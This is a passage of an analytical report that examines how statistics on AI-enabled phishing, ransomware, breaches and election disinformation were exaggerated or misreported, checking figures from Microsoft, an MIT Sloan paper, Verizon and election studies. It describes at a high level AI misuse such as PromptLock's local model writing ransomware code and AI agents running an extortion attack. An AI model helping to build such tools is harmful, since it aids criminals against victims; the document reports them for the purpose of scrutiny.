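In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that "AI-automated" phishing emails got 54% of recipients to click, while "standard attempts" got 12%. It cited no source for these rates, but two sentences later it claimed that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, with a footnote citing the 2024 trial. The trial's abstract contains all three numbers and the phrase "AI-automated", so the click rates almost certainly came from there too.

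Microsoft's version left out the most important comparison, the human experts who also got 54%. It also described one adapted spam email, sent to about 26 people, as "standard attempts". According to the same report, Microsoft screens an average of five billion emails a day. It was therefore in a far better position than a university team to measure real attacks, and a reader would naturally assume that it had done so.

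Journalists and Microsoft both misreported the phishing trial. TechCabal's *AI writes better scam emails than humans; here's why that matters* (2025) wrongly credited the finding to Microsoft's own researchers. PC Gamer's headline said people were falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5 times more often "than human ones", but the trial had found no difference between AI and skilled humans. A Microsoft summary listed the trial's 54% click rate under "Speed", although click rates don't measure speed.

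By April 2026, Microsoft was presenting the 54% figure as its own observation. In *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), it wrote that when criminals build AI into phishing operations, "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%", against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Microsoft called this a 450% increase, but going from 12% to 54% is an increase of 350%, the figure that Heiding and colleagues gave. Microsoft might have found the same two percentages in its own data by then, but that is very unlikely.

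So within 16 months a laboratory result about 101 volunteers had become a claim about observed misuse. The post also told security managers that the number "changes the risk calculus for every organization". A manager who took this literally would put a 54% click rate into the company's threat model and might spend the budget on stopping clicks. The better-supported finding is that tailoring an email to each of thousands of people had become very cheap, which points to a rise in the number of tailored attempts.

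### What happened outside the laboratory

Reported losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal hijacks or imitates a work email account to divert a payment, changed little in the two years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Victims reported losses of about $2.7 billion to the FBI in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. These totals cover only victims who complain, but they should have jumped if AI had made ordinary phishing several times more effective soon after ChatGPT's release.

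The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 1.6 million phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2023. *Engineered Persuasion* cites a count of 1,003,924 for the first quarter of 2025. Verizon's analysts were therefore right about the period they studied.

*Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the email security company Proofpoint detected 4.5 times as much phishing in Europe as the year before, and 1.5 times as much worldwide. Part of the European rise may only mean that Proofpoint was scanning more email, but detections per million messages still rose 3.2 times, according to TechRadar's *European cyber threats are growing much faster than other regions*.

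The steepest rise Poireault mentions was in the UK, where phishing grew sixfold. AI translation does not easily explain this, because it should matter most in countries whose languages foreign criminals write badly, and English was never much of an obstacle. Easier research and writing could still explain some of the growth, as could criminal services that don't involve writing.

One of these was Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that sent tens of millions of phishing emails a month and defeated ordinary two-step login checks by intercepting logins as victims made them. Microsoft attributed about 62% of the phishing it blocked to Tycoon2FA at the service's peak. Several major phishing techniques declined for months after Microsoft and Europol seized the service's web addresses in early 2026. Then, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), email phishing rose sharply at the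 end of the third quarter. Swings this large make it impossible to determine AI's share of phishing from the totals.

In Proofpoint's data on real attacks, users clicked on 2.0 of every 100 threat messages delivered worldwide, and on 8.3 of every 100 in Europe. These figures mix crude and tailored emails, and many of the messages may have gone unread, so they don't refute the 54% click rate for a well-aimed email. But a company that applied 54% to all the phishing it receives would overstate the worldwide click rate by a factor of 27.

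Some criminals use AI in the way the 2024 trial suggested they would. Campus Technology's *Researchers* (2026) describes a campaign Microsoft uncovered in which attackers used AI to tailor emails to each victim's role and automated the whole attack. The emails led victims to enter a code on a genuine Microsoft login page, which let the attackers in without a password. Good writing helped get victims to that page, but the attackers still needed the login trick to get in.

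### Proofpoint's evidence that AI makes attackers careless

In November 2026, Proofpoint's principal threat researcher, Selena Larson, told a security conference in Dublin that the idea of AI making attackers "better, faster and stronger" was "marketing nonsense". *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports her examples. A group that Proofpoint calls TA4903 had long run skilful scams impersonating US government bodies. After it started using AI, its emails often didn't match their own subject lines and attachments, and some had no text at all. Its AI-built phishing websites all looked alike, which made them easier to spot. Larson also thinks that perfect regional grammar can make an email less believable, since real colleagues misspell things.

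This is direct evidence about real attackers, which most of the debate lacks, and it counts heavily against any claim that AI automatically makes phishing more sophisticated. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI makes phishing cheaper. Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale. A blank email costs its sender almost nothing, and a group that sends ten times as many emails and spoils half of them still sends five times as many usable ones. As with Google's first AI-built zero-day, analysts may also miss the cases where the AI's work was good.

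In the same week, Larson's colleague Daniel Blackford, Proofpoint's vice president of threat research, said that until the previous year he could have called attackers' AI "a bit too hyped up", but that most groups had adopted it in the past six to eight months. Proofpoint's *Europe’s Threat Landscape in 2026* (2026) describes criminals' campaigns as "increasingly sophisticated and localised". Blackford's remark is compatible with Larson's, because a tool can spread quickly among people who use it badly. The report's claim of increasing sophistication is much harder to reconcile with her examples.

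### What defenders changed

For years, companies trained staff to look for bad spelling and clumsy grammar. That advice never worked well against skilled criminals, and AI has made it weak against unskilled ones too. Sandle (2026) tells businesses in *AI is making phishing harder to spot* that the traditional warning signs are becoming less reliable. Proofpoint makes a similar point in The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), though the company also has a detection method to promote. It is much less clear how many employers have rewritten their training.

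The 2024 trial suggests what could replace the old advice. Volunteers who became suspicious most often pointed to the sender's address, and they trusted the spelling and layout of the AI's emails as much as those of the experts' emails. About 40% of respondents in the AI groups said the personal details had made them trust the email. Staff therefore need to learn that an email can be unsafe even if its author knows what they are working on. Checking an unusual request through another channel, such as a phone call to a known number, works however well the email is written.

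Filters built on language models may help too. In the same trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 15%, which would be unworkable for an office that gets thousands of genuine emails a day.

A stronger login is the measure that depends least on who is right about AI. Microsoft recommends "phishing-resistant" multifactor authentication for every account, such as a security key that works only on the genuine website. It would stop a fake login page like Tycoon2FA's whether a person or a model had written the email, though it can't stop an employee from paying a false invoice. Larson, a sceptic, reached much the same conclusion, saying that defence "is going to remain the same".

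## Ransomware and breach statistics that gave AI too much credit

The 54% click rate that Microsoft misreported came from an experiment, but a more alarming number about ransomware spread through the security press that same year with no measurement of AI use behind it. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks to criminals who use AI. Two of the paper's four researchers belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at MIT's business school. The other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk.

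### How the researchers got 80.83%

Siegel and colleagues counted 2,811 ransomware events and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to AI. They also listed the number of attacks by each of eight gangs that they said used AI, and those numbers add up to exactly 2,272. So they counted every attack by a listed gang as an AI attack, whether or not anyone had found evidence of AI in it.

The total of 2,811 is exactly the sum of the 2024 column in a later table of yearly figures for ten gangs. It therefore covers ten gangs in one year, although the text describes it as all recorded incidents for 2023 and 2024. The 20% of attacks that supposedly did not involve AI are those by Play and Medusa, the two gangs missing from the first list. But the later table's heading calls all ten gangs "AI associated", so by the researchers' own labels, the share of attacks involving AI should have been 100%.

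| Gang | Events in 2024 | Counted as AI attacks | Source cited beside the gang's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | 93 | Security company's account of stopping the gang |
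| DragonForce | 84 | 84 | Notice of an attack on one victim |
| FunkSec | 74 | 74 | Security company's report on the gang's use of AI |
| Play | 340 | 0 | None |
| Medusa | 199 | 0 | None |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 | |

The only source listed for each of four gangs, which together account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, is a CISA advisory. Pivot to AI's *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* (2025) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont's objection that "CISA never said AI anywhere". The source for Akira is a forecast. A longer list of 29 attackers also cites a Microsoft blog post and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub, but Siegel and colleagues don't explain what either shows about these gangs.

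FunkSec is the only gang whose cited source is about its actual use of AI. Counting FunkSec alone would give 74 of 2,811, or 2.6%. That is not a good estimate either, because other gangs may have used AI undetected and FunkSec may not have used it in every attack.

### From "utilizing AI" to "AI-driven"

Siegel and colleagues call the attacks "AI-Driven" in the paper's subtitle and write in the executive summary that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Their most careful wording, which attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", is on the eighth page, where a busy reader may never see it.

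The difference matters a lot for a threat model. A gang that translates its ransom notes with a chatbot is using AI, but it would have carried out the same attacks without it. Suppose that gangs using AI really do commit 80% of attacks, and that AI lets them carry out *k* times as many as they otherwise would. Then:

share of attacks due to AI = 80% × (1 − 1/*k*)

If AI makes no difference to the number of attacks, the share of attacks due to AI is zero. If it raises the gangs' output by 10%, the share is about 7%, and if it doubles their output, the share is 40%. The share would reach the full 80% only if the gangs couldn't carry out any attacks without AI, but LockBit, the largest of them, was attacking companies years before ChatGPT existed.

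### Older malware presented as AI

Siegel and colleagues also describe WannaCry and NotPetya as "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". Both were worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) that spread worldwide in 2017. They followed fixed instructions and exploited known flaws in Windows. They needed little human help once released, but that makes them automated rather than AI-powered, and worms had been automated for decades. The paper's more recent example, EyeSpy, is a security company's demonstration, described on the cited page as a "proof-of-concept".

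Many of the paper's other examples have the same problem. The Clop gang's software picks out valuable files, Conti's looks for backups to delete, and LockBit's often starts encrypting at night or on weekends. Ordinary code or a person can do all of this. If "AI" covers any software that acts without someone at the keyboard, a defender can't learn anything from a high percentage about what language models have changed.

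### How the figure spread

In mid-2025, MIT's own centre, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, promoted the strong version of the claim, telling readers in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that the researchers had been "able to determine" that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. MIT Sloan then published an article titled, according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence".

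Trade publications picked up the statistic in September. On the 11th, Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, reported that 80% of attacks "now rely on AI", and Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that criminals were deploying AI agents able to run whole ransomware campaigns. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) turned a label applied to gangs into a measure of how often attackers used AI, which it put at "80.8% of the time". CISO Platform published the same text under the same title for an audience of security chiefs.

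The 20% in TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, meant Play and Medusa in the data. Yeo & Yeo's business advice post *80% of Malware Is Powered by AI* extended the claim from ransomware to all malware and added that most cyberattacks are "no longer driven by human hackers". Neither Sivesind nor TechRadar asked how the researchers had detected AI in an attack. Sivesind printed four of the eight gangs' totals next to the 2,272, and adding up the full list takes about a minute.

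### Criticism and withdrawal

Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He said it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware gang as using AI, and that the description was untrue of many gangs he monitored. He also said that Emotet, one of its examples, had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who found the switch that stopped WannaCry in 2017, wrote that the paper seemed to count a gang if it used AI "for anything in any capacity", and never explained how anyone knew the gang used it. He had also tracked many of the gangs at work and said they had not used AI.

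Hutchins added that several of the gangs had died out before 2023. This is a fair criticism of the paper's examples, such as Maze, but not of the 80.83% figure, because all eight gangs in that count have attacks listed for both 2023 and 2024. Outsiders also can't easily check what the two men know about the gangs, since neither published case files, and a gang member could ask a chatbot for help without leaving any sign in the victim's network. But the case against the figure doesn't depend on their word, because the researchers made a claim about 2,272 attacks and showed no evidence of AI in any of them.

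Both critics saw a marketing motive behind the paper. According to Pivot to AI, Safe Security sells an AI agent product that it advertises as developed with MIT, and the company used the paper as evidence of the problem the product is meant to solve. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that two MIT professors sit on Safe Security's board and that the company funds the collaboration. The paper's cover lists Safe Security as the employer of two of the researchers, but the paper doesn't mention the funding or the board seats. It recommends AI-driven risk measurement as one defence, citing a post on Safe Security's blog. This commercial interest is a reason to check the paper's figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

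By early November 2025, MIT Sloan had taken the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The call for a way to measure AI use is hard to reconcile with the paper's having already reported it as a percentage to two decimal places.

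MIT Sloan also rewrote its article, now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church), and removed the references to the paper. The article still recommends automatic patching, autonomous defences and better reporting to executives, as the paper did, so the advice evidently did not depend on the 80% figure.

The centre had not announced a revised paper by mid-2026. Neither its *Newsletter #61* (2025), the first after the withdrawal, nor its *Newsletter #63* (2026) mentions one. Newsletter #61 describes a different study, in which the centre's researchers examined more than 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents from 2023 to 2025. That study was not a census, but 70 cases in three years is far fewer than 2,272 in one. The 2025 paper needed a method for identifying AI-driven attacks. In January 2026 the centre and two partners won a €700,000 grant for a project that will,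 according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026), "distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones".

A much lower figure was also in circulation. CIO Dive cites an IBM report that found AI was involved in 16% of breaches, a third of which featured deepfakes (faked audio or video). IBM counted breaches rather than relying on the reputations of gangs. But its figure covers breaches of all kinds, so it can't replace the 80% for ransomware, and "involved" has the same weakness as "utilizing".

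### PromptLock, a laboratory prototype mistaken for a criminal's tool

In August 2025, the security company ESET mistook a university research prototype for the first AI-powered ransomware in the wild, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. ESET named it PromptLock, while the researchers who built it called it "Ransomware 3.0". ESET's announcement seemed to support the 80% figure, which was still spreading at the time.

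Conventional ransomware carries its own attack code, but the prototype carried plain-English instructions, which it passed to gpt-oss:20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. The model then wrote short programs during the attack to explore the infected computer, copy its files and encrypt them. Because the model ran locally, OpenAI had no chance to notice or block the requests. Antivirus software may also find the code harder to recognize because it is newly written each time.

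ESET was right that PromptLock used a language model to produce ransomware code. But it was a mistake to treat the program as observed misuse, because no criminal had deployed it and it had added nothing to the number of attacks. PromptLock belonged in a threat model as a technique to watch, not as a reason to raise the estimate of current losses.

There were good reasons to expect ransomware gangs to be slow to adopt AI. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that money drives change in cybercrime more than technology does, and that criminals gain little by innovating when their existing methods work. The ransomware boom of the late 2010s came from new business models, while the techniques had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* adds that the top gangs already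 have skilled programmers, while code from a chatbot has never been tested against real defences. It accepts that FunkSec had probably used AI to help develop its ransomware, but treats this as an isolated case.

Some sceptics also went too far. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as writing, "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". FunkSec was already an exception, and within a year the statement was out of date. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* described the JadePuffer attack, in which one hacker used AI agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. RUSI's argument about money may help explain why this kind of attack could spread, because a criminal who can do a gang's work alone doesn't have to share the ransom. But one attack doesn't show what share of ransomware uses AI, and it doesn't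 support a percentage calculated for 2024.

### Verizon's 31%

Verizon's annual breach report is one of the most widely used sources on how attackers get in. Its 2026 edition found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. For the first time in the report's 19 years, this was more common than using stolen credentials, such as passwords. The figure does not show who or what found the flaw, or whether AI helped to exploit it.

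Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) labeled all breaches that began with exploited vulnerabilities as AI-related. Its first sentence claimed that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials. Verizon is partly to blame, because its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), said that 31% of breaches start with exploited flaws "in an AI world". A hurried reader could easily take that phrase as part of what Verizon had counted.

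AI's true share of breaches could be lower than 31% or, in principle, higher. Attackers exploited flaws before they had language models, so some of the 31% surely happened without AI's help. But AI may have helped with some of the other 69%, for instance by writing the email that got an employee to give up a password.

Verizon reported that attackers typically researched or used AI help for 15 techniques, and some for as many as 50. These counts show how widely attackers tried AI but don't measure how much it helped them, and "researched" could mean no more than asking a chatbot a question. Verizon judged that AI's main effect so far was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". It also said that attackers were using AI to exploit known flaws faster, cutting the time defenders have from months to hours. This was a real change from its 2024 report.

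Verizon warned that its assessment might already be obsolete. The data came from 2025, before the newest models, and Reuters noted that they did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced six weeks before the report. A security manager reading the report in May 2026 could therefore overstate AI's role by treating the 31% as a measure of AI attacks, or understate it by assuming that "techniques defenders already know," a description of attackers in 2025, still applied.

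### Did the statistics change what defenders did?

There is little public evidence that any company moved money or staff because of these numbers. The closest example is Safe Security's use of the 80% figure in its marketing, and nobody has shown how many sales that produced. Sivesind based a list of priorities on the figure, starting with automatic patching and continuous monitoring. Those two measures would also have better protected a company against ordinary ransomware.

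Other items on the list could have done more harm. Sivesind also recommended autonomous and deceptive defence systems, which mislead intruders with decoys, and urged security leaders to see their work as an "AI arms race". Beaumont, an incident responder, wrote that attackers mostly get in with stolen passwords and through unpatched devices at the edge of a network. A small company that bought a decoy system before fixing those would have spent its budget in the wrong order. The Reuters headline carried a similar risk, because "AI-detected vulnerabilities" sounds like a new kind of flaw that calls for a new product. Yet organizations had fully patched only about a quarter of the critical flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. On the day of the report, Verizon's Daniel Lawson called security fundamentals "the most effective defense", while its security chief, Nasrin Rezai, told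 Reuters that "we need to fight AI with AI". The two statements are compatible, since Rezai was talking about using AI to build and test software, but hers is easier to use in marketing.

The damage to credibility is easier to see. Bowman warned that researchers who understate AI lose the trust of people who can see that it works, and overstatement also erodes trust. Hutchins complained that papers like this one make it harder to get people to take cybersecurity seriously. In late 2025, Infosecurity Magazine grouped the 80% paper with Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign that used Claude, and it advised security teams to treat both with suspicion. Anthropic had described a specific campaign on its own service, while Siegel and colleagues had labeled eight gangs, but readers who had just seen one AI statistic discredited were less willing to trust the next claim.

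## Warnings of mass AI disinformation, from GPT-2 to the 2024 elections

Unlike the 80% ransomware figure, which misdescribed past attacks, most warnings about AI and disinformation (falsehoods spread to deceive) were forecasts that nobody could check until the elections were over. The warnings began years before ChatGPT with GPT-2, a language model that is primitive by today's standards.

### The staged release of GPT-2

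On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for a page or more, but released only a much smaller version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, lists four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing.

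OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water and produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar topics. The lab called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

The headlines were less tentative. The Guardian's, preserved in Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the model's creators, though OpenAI's post doesn't contain it. A day later, the Independent dropped the "may" in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). The article also described a fear of "unstoppable quantities of fabricated news", where OpenAI had written only that such technologies were making fake content cheaper. Nine months later, Sophos still used a version of the phrase in the headline *AI wordsmith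 too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019).

The academic reaction, by contrast, was largely negative, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Many language researchers claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no good reason to withhold it.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in steps. MIT Technology Review puts the February version at 8% of the full model's size and the next at about a quarter. A version half the full size followed in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the evidence the lab had gathered by then:

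- In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the lab considered too low to rely on alone.
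- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

The last finding is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI was looking for misuse before the full model was public. The half-size version, which wrote almost as credibly, had been public for less than three months. The evidence therefore supported releasing the full model, which added little to what people could already download, but it could not show that the original worry was baseless. OpenAI's prediction about cost was sound. The press overstated the model's capability by claiming it was too dangerous for the public to have, when it needed several tries to write a good page.

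### Forecasts for the 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and by then anyone could make fake images and voices as well as text. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and wrote that AI was amplifying it. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later review of the evidence, collects other warnings from 2023 and 2024, including a warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a claim that anyone who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention. It also cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. These answers are not forecasts, since a researcher could be very worried about an outcome they thought unlikely.

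Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies faked media, was more cautious about the size of the effect. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, an August 2024 debate (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), he wrote that AI misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election" but that nobody knew how much. This forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong, since a single changed vote would make it true. It is also of little use to election officials, who need to know whether to prepare for a few fakes or many.

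Some researchers, including the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicted in 2023 that mass AI disinformation would not occur. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI made false content easier to create but no easier to distribute. They deserve credit for saying so before the 2024 elections.

### What researchers counted afterwards

After the elections, Kapoor and Narayanan analyzed every case in a database that WIRED had kept during 2024, and the Knight First Amendment Institute published the results as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis had openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the remaining cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes worldwide.

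For each deceptive case, the researchers estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars per fake. Although that is a trivial expense for one video, it would be prohibitive for ten thousand, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of increase in volume that AI brought to phishing. A list of individually newsworthy fakes would be a poor place to look for such an increase.

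The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, followed several elections through news reports and other public sources. TechInformed reports the institute's count of elections with AI interference, and IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports its counts of viral fakes. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) published its own count for France.

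| Who counted | Where and when | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | 112 national elections from January 2023 to spring 2024 | Elections with AI interference | 19 |
| Alan Turing Institute | UK general election, 2024 | Viral AI fakes | 16 |
| Alan Turing Institute | European Parliament and French elections, 2024 | Viral AI fakes | 11 |
| German Council on Foreign Relations | France, January to July 2024 | AI cases of any kind in 482 news articles | 14 |
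| WIRED | Worldwide, 2024 | Known uses of AI, including harmless ones | 78 |
| German Marshall Fund | Worldwide, from September 2023 | Election deepfakes | 133 |

The numbers can't be added or compared directly, because each group used its own definition. One count includes more cases for France alone than another includes for France and the European Parliament election combined. But every count is in the tens or low hundreds, in a period when billions of people could vote.

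The Alan Turing Institute found "far higher" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the US presidential election than in earlier elections that year, though the volumes were still moderate, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary of the institute's final report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In a survey the summary cites, 48% of American respondents felt that deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. That is hard to reconcile with the moderate volumes, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds. Still, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee only that the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any result in 2024, which does not rule one out.

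Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had better data than any outside group. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024) wrote that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's services around that year's major elections. This figure compares AI content on those topics with misinformation on every topic, including fake cures and celebrity hoaxes, so AI's share of political misinformation alone was probably higher. Meta didn't publish that share.

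### Cheap fakes and the problem of finding an audience

The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found that "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. A cheap fake is real footage that someone has cut, slowed down or mislabelled, which doesn't require AI. One video slowed Kamala Harris's speech to make her sound drunk. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech in which the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said his opponent would not win.

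Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters got a phone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. It was the best-known AI fake of the year, but because it was a fixed recording, a voice impersonator could have made it too. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind it $6 million under rules that apply to such calls with or without AI.

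A fake also has to reach people and seem credible to them. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on several covert campaigns that had used its models, all of which mixed AI text with human work. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped the operators write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, getting the material in front of people "in a way that seems credible". Clegg similarly wrote that most of the covert networks Meta removed had struggled to build real audiences.

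The Turing Institute tracked who spread three famous US deepfakes. The ten most influential accounts that shared a fake Harris video all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, with no sign of bots, and the video peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. For a faked image of a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, the top ten included three news organizations and a fact-checker. They correctly called the image fake, but their posts also showed it to more people.

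People who do see a fake may not change their vote. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a 2017 analysis of 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In a later experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. If professionals with a billion-dollar advertising budget can barely change votes, a stranger with an image generator is unlikely to do better. Kapoor and Narayanan add that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and don't need it to be well made.

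*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes part of this account. It found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because being caught with a hidden fake could bring a lawsuit or damage their reputation. On this view, social norms held back deceptive fakes more than cost or distribution did. This matters for forecasting because a shortage of distribution channels might last, but norms can change within one election cycle, and they never restrained foreign intelligence services much.

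### What the counts could have missed

Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that little evidence supported either the "sky is falling" predictions or the confident verdict afterwards that 2024 was the "AI election that wasn't". Counts of AI fakes include only those that somebody recognized as fake, so they are more likely to miss convincing fakes than clumsy ones.

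How much this matters depends on how many fakes went unnoticed. If AI fakes were 1% of the misinformation Meta's fact-checkers rated, and the fact-checkers had missed nine out of ten AI fakes but nothing else, the true share would be about 9%. Most misinformation would still have been made with older methods, but ten times as many AI fakes as the fact-checkers found would be a serious matter for the people shown in them.

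Private messages are harder to account for because nobody outside an encrypted WhatsApp group can see what its members share. In India, Meta funded a tipline where users could send suspected deepfakes, but it could find only fakes that someone already suspected. Meta's figures also leave out other companies' platforms. Clegg wrote that operators linked to Russia had posted fake videos about the US election on X and Telegram instead.

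The counts also don't measure slow damage to trust or harm to the people depicted, and a study of only whether fakes changed the result would miss both. Stockwell reported that some British voters couldn't tell whether election material was real, and that deepfake pornography of female politicians had distressed its targets and might discourage women from standing. Some people also dismissed real events as AI-generated. After Biden's televised withdrawal from the presidential race, a rumour spread that the address was fake because his skin looked the wrong colour.

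The warnings may also have helped prevent the harm they predicted. Dozens of technology companies signed an accord against deceptive election AI in February 2024, and Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the main US candidates in the month before the vote. Many of those requests were surely jokes, and nobody knows how many would have led to disinformation. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) notes that people quickly exposed the Biden call and the fakes in Taiwan's election.

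The precautions probably explain some of why there was so little AI disinformation in the 2024 elections, but not most of it. Anyone whose request Meta refused could download an unrestricted image generator and run it at home. Many people edited old footage instead, which suggests they didn't think AI was worth the trouble.

### Chatbots that argue

AI can deceive people with fake images of events, but chatbots can also change minds by arguing. Experiments published in late 2025 found that they do so better than most political advertising. Lin and colleagues, writing in Nature, had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of video ads in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters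 about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

In a study published in Science, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 AI models were with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across more than 700 political issues. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

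These results challenge the argument that mass persuasion hardly ever works, but they measure capability under test conditions. The participants had agreed to a political conversation with a machine and were paid for it, whereas a voter at home can close the chat. A 3.9-point shift in how warmly people rate a candidate also doesn't mean that 3.9% of the vote would shift.

The objection that propagandists lack distribution is weaker for chatbots than for fake images. A covert operator would still have to lure voters into a conversation, but companies with popular chatbots already have hundreds of millions of people using them to ask questions. A threat model for elections should therefore treat a slanted mainstream chatbot separately from a deepfake, because the attackers and defences differ. The lack of mass AI disinformation in the 2024 elections is hardly evidence about the risk from slanted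 chatbots.

### The campaigns of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

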